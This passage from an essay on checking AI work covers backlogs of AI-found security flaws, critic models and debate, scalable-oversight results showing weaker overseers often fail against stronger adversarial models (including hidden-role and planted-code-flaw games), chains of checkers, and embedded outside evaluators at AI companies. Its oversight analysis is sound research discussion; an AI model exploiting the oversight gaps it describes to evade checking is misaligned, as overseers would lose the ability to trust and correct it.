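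### Security flaws found faster than people can fix them

It is much easier to check that a program has a flaw than that it has none. One working attack proves that a flaw exists, but any number of failed attacks could all have missed one. AI systems that search for flaws should therefore be among the easiest machine agents to check, but they have produced more reports than people can deal with.

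In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws, to help them secure their software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported a month later that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than how fast they could find them. To verify a flaw, a reviewer reproduces it, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a report for the maintainers who look after the program. Many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

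By November the backlog was much larger. These figures, for flaws of all degrees of seriousness, come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026):

| Stage on 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws reported by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside experts | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Disclosed, according to a separate ledger | 5,087 |
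| Marked as fixed in that ledger | 217 |

The experts had reviewed another 1,368 flaws since 26 August, or about 20 a day. At that rate, they would need more than four years to review the remaining 31,590, even if the models found nothing else. Repairs were further behind. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later count of 629 patched flaws, compared with 217 earlier, but that is still only 12% of those disclosed.

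The backlog supports Catalini, Hui and Wu's prediction, but some of the missing reviews may not be worth doing. About 94% of the reviewed reports were correct. If each review takes three hours, reviewing 100 reports takes 300 hours. Maintainers have to understand a real flaw anyway before they can fix it, so the reviews save them only the 18 hours they would have spent on the six false reports. Like the tax firm, Anthropic might sensibly stop checking.

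Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, describes a service from October that sends reports to maintainers without human review if they opt in. This saves time overall if the unreviewed reports are as accurate as the reviewed ones, but the volunteers who maintain the software now do all the checking. The models were also worse at judging how serious flaws were than at identifying real ones. In the May figures, outside reviewers confirmed that 90.6% of the flaws Mythos Preview had rated as serious were real, but agreed with the rating in only 62.4% of cases. A maintainer who relied on the model's ratings would often work on the wrong flaw first.

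Delay has become more dangerous too, because other people's models may find the same flaw. From January 2027, Anthropic will normally wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing a serious flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old limit was based on the assumption that people wrote fixes at human speed and nobody else was likely to find the flaw. The new limits do not apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed.

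Patching software in a hurry can break it. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that the number of publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. They also list outages that month at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two American government agencies, which suggest that hasty patches are causing failures. If companies are installing patches before testing them properly, this is the unverified deployment that Catalini, Hui and Wu predicted.

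Machines can speed up fixing software flaws as well as finding them. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to the companies not having to go through volunteer maintainers and the disclosure process. Repairs to open-source software are therefore limited partly by a shortage of people with the authority and time to make changes, which better checking would not fix.

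In *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, Saxe (2026) argues that machines may never take over the whole job, because some flaws depend on what the software is for and who should be allowed to do what, and no specification fully captures what people want. For example, if a hospital's program lets every doctor read every patient's file, this might be a serious flaw or a deliberate choice for emergencies. A machine can detect that the program allows this, but somebody at the hospital has to decide whether it should.

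### Advice that takes years to judge

A programmer can test code immediately, but a patient may have to wait years to learn whether medical advice was good. Suppose an AI system advises patients with slow-growing tumours on whether to have surgery, and the difference in survival takes ten years to appear. By then, the developer will have replaced the system many times, so the evidence will be about a system that nobody uses any more.

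Advice about business strategy is harder still to check because each decision is different and there are few of them. If an adviser is right about 60% of yes-or-no decisions, a coin toss would be right about 50%. After *n* decisions, the share that a coin gets right has a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*, which shrinks to five percentage points, half the adviser's advantage, only after 100 decisions. A company that makes one such decision a year would need a century to distinguish the adviser from a coin with reasonable confidence. People might also disagree about which decisions were right, since nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

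The principal can still check parts of the advice. A patient can find out whether the studies an AI system cites exist, and a manager can check the arithmetic in a forecast. These checks will catch some bad advice, but advice can be wrong even if every citation and sum is correct, because it also depends on how the adviser weighs the evidence.

### Machines that help people check

A second AI system can make these judgements easier by criticising the first. The person can then check only the mistakes the critic points out instead of searching the whole answer, and confirming a mistake is often easier than finding it.

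Even a mediocre critic can be worthwhile if it is cheap. When the tax firm's agent gets 1% of returns wrong, the firm doesn't check them, and errors cost it an average of $50 per return. Suppose a critic costs $1 per return, notices 60% of the errors and also raises a false alarm about 5% of correct returns. An accountant spends $50 of time on each return that the critic flags, and can recognise the real errors once they have been pointed out. The average cost per return is then:

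- $1 for the critic;
- about $2.80 for the accountant, who reads about 5.6% of the returns;
- $20 for the errors that the critic misses.

The total is about $24, less than half the cost without checks. An accountant reading every return would notice more errors but cost too much. The critic makes checking worthwhile again by showing the accountant where to look.

The critic is less useful if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent, as two copies of one model may. The firm can measure this by planting errors, but it should plant the kinds the agent makes, since the critic may be good at finding other kinds.

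In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker system judges between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped it would be harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. For example, one system might say that a scan shows a swollen appendix, and the other might reply that the first has measured the wrong part of the bowel. The judge then only has to check that measurement instead of diagnosing the patient.

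Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to questions about it, and judges who could not read the story then answered the questions. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Debate also raised the accuracy of weaker models acting as judges from 48% to 76%. But the debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. A judge of medical or strategic advice would have less solid evidence.

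The judge may also do worse as the systems get further ahead of it. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied this with four games between stronger and weaker models. It used Elo ratings, the scale that ranks chess players. A player rated 400 points below an opponent scores, on average, about one point in 11 games.

Engels and colleagues considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees one that is stronger still. From the results of the games, they calculated how often this would succeed when the last system was 400 points above the first overseer:

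| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw that another model planted in code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

The rates fell further when the gap was larger. The opponent in these contests is trying to win, so the results provide little evidence about how well a weaker model would find honest mistakes. They are still a reason not to assume that machines will be able to check whatever machines can produce.

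Yet a large gap in ability does not always matter. Lean's kernel is a simple program that could never discover a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but it can check one written by a far more capable system because each step is easy to check. The hope is that debate and critique can break other kinds of work into similar steps. Khan and colleagues' quotations did this to some extent, but nobody has shown how to do it for a disputed medical judgement.

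### Who checks the checkers

A principal who relies on a checker has to ask whether it is any good, even when the checker is Lean. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. Lean's developers already advised people to run important proofs through several independently written checkers. If a flawed proof had a 1% chance of getting past each of three checkers, and their bugs were unrelated, it would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting past all three.

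Breitner also wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof that it is correct. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used his program to check it.

Nobody can formally prove that an auditor is honest, so a principal who relies on an inspector, a licensing board or an insurer must also trust them. Shapiro's paradox about guardians therefore remains. Shapiro added that the more a society tries to control trust through guardians, the more it comes to depend on trust.

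Each layer of checking can cost less than the one below it. If a hospital's surgeons make 10,000 decisions a year, an inspector might review 1,000 of them, and an outside expert might review 50 of the inspector's reports. The outside expert costs little and gives the inspector a reason to be careful. But the expert needs to be independent. An expert who trained with the inspector and hopes for more work from the hospital may add little beyond reassurance.

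Machine agents can hand parts of a task to other agents, which creates longer chains of checkers. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero suggest that each agent should monitor the agent it delegates to and pass a signed report back up the chain. They also recommend dividing a task until someone can verify each part. This would make more work easy to check, though every part can be correct without the whole being what the principal wanted.

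Reports can also lose information as they pass up a chain of agents. If each agent has a 90% chance of noticing a fault and passing it on, a fault that must pass through four agents has only a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of reaching the principal. The principal can guard against this by sometimes directly inspecting work at the bottom of the chain. A signature shows which agent made a false report, but someone still has to discover that it is false.

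AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

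In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Access helps with hidden action, because an evaluator inside the company can see records the company would never publish. The right to publish helps with Shapiro's problem, because other experts can examine the evaluator's reasoning. But outsiders cannot tell whether a redacted passage contained a trade secret or something embarrassing, and an evaluator with a fixed scope may not be free to investigate a worrying finding outside it. The companies also chose their evaluators, as vendors choose their auditors under AIUC's certificate, so an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful.

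METR can compare the two companies because it examines both, but a weakness in its methods could mislead the public about both. The other three organisations at OpenAI reduce this risk only where they examine the same things as METR.
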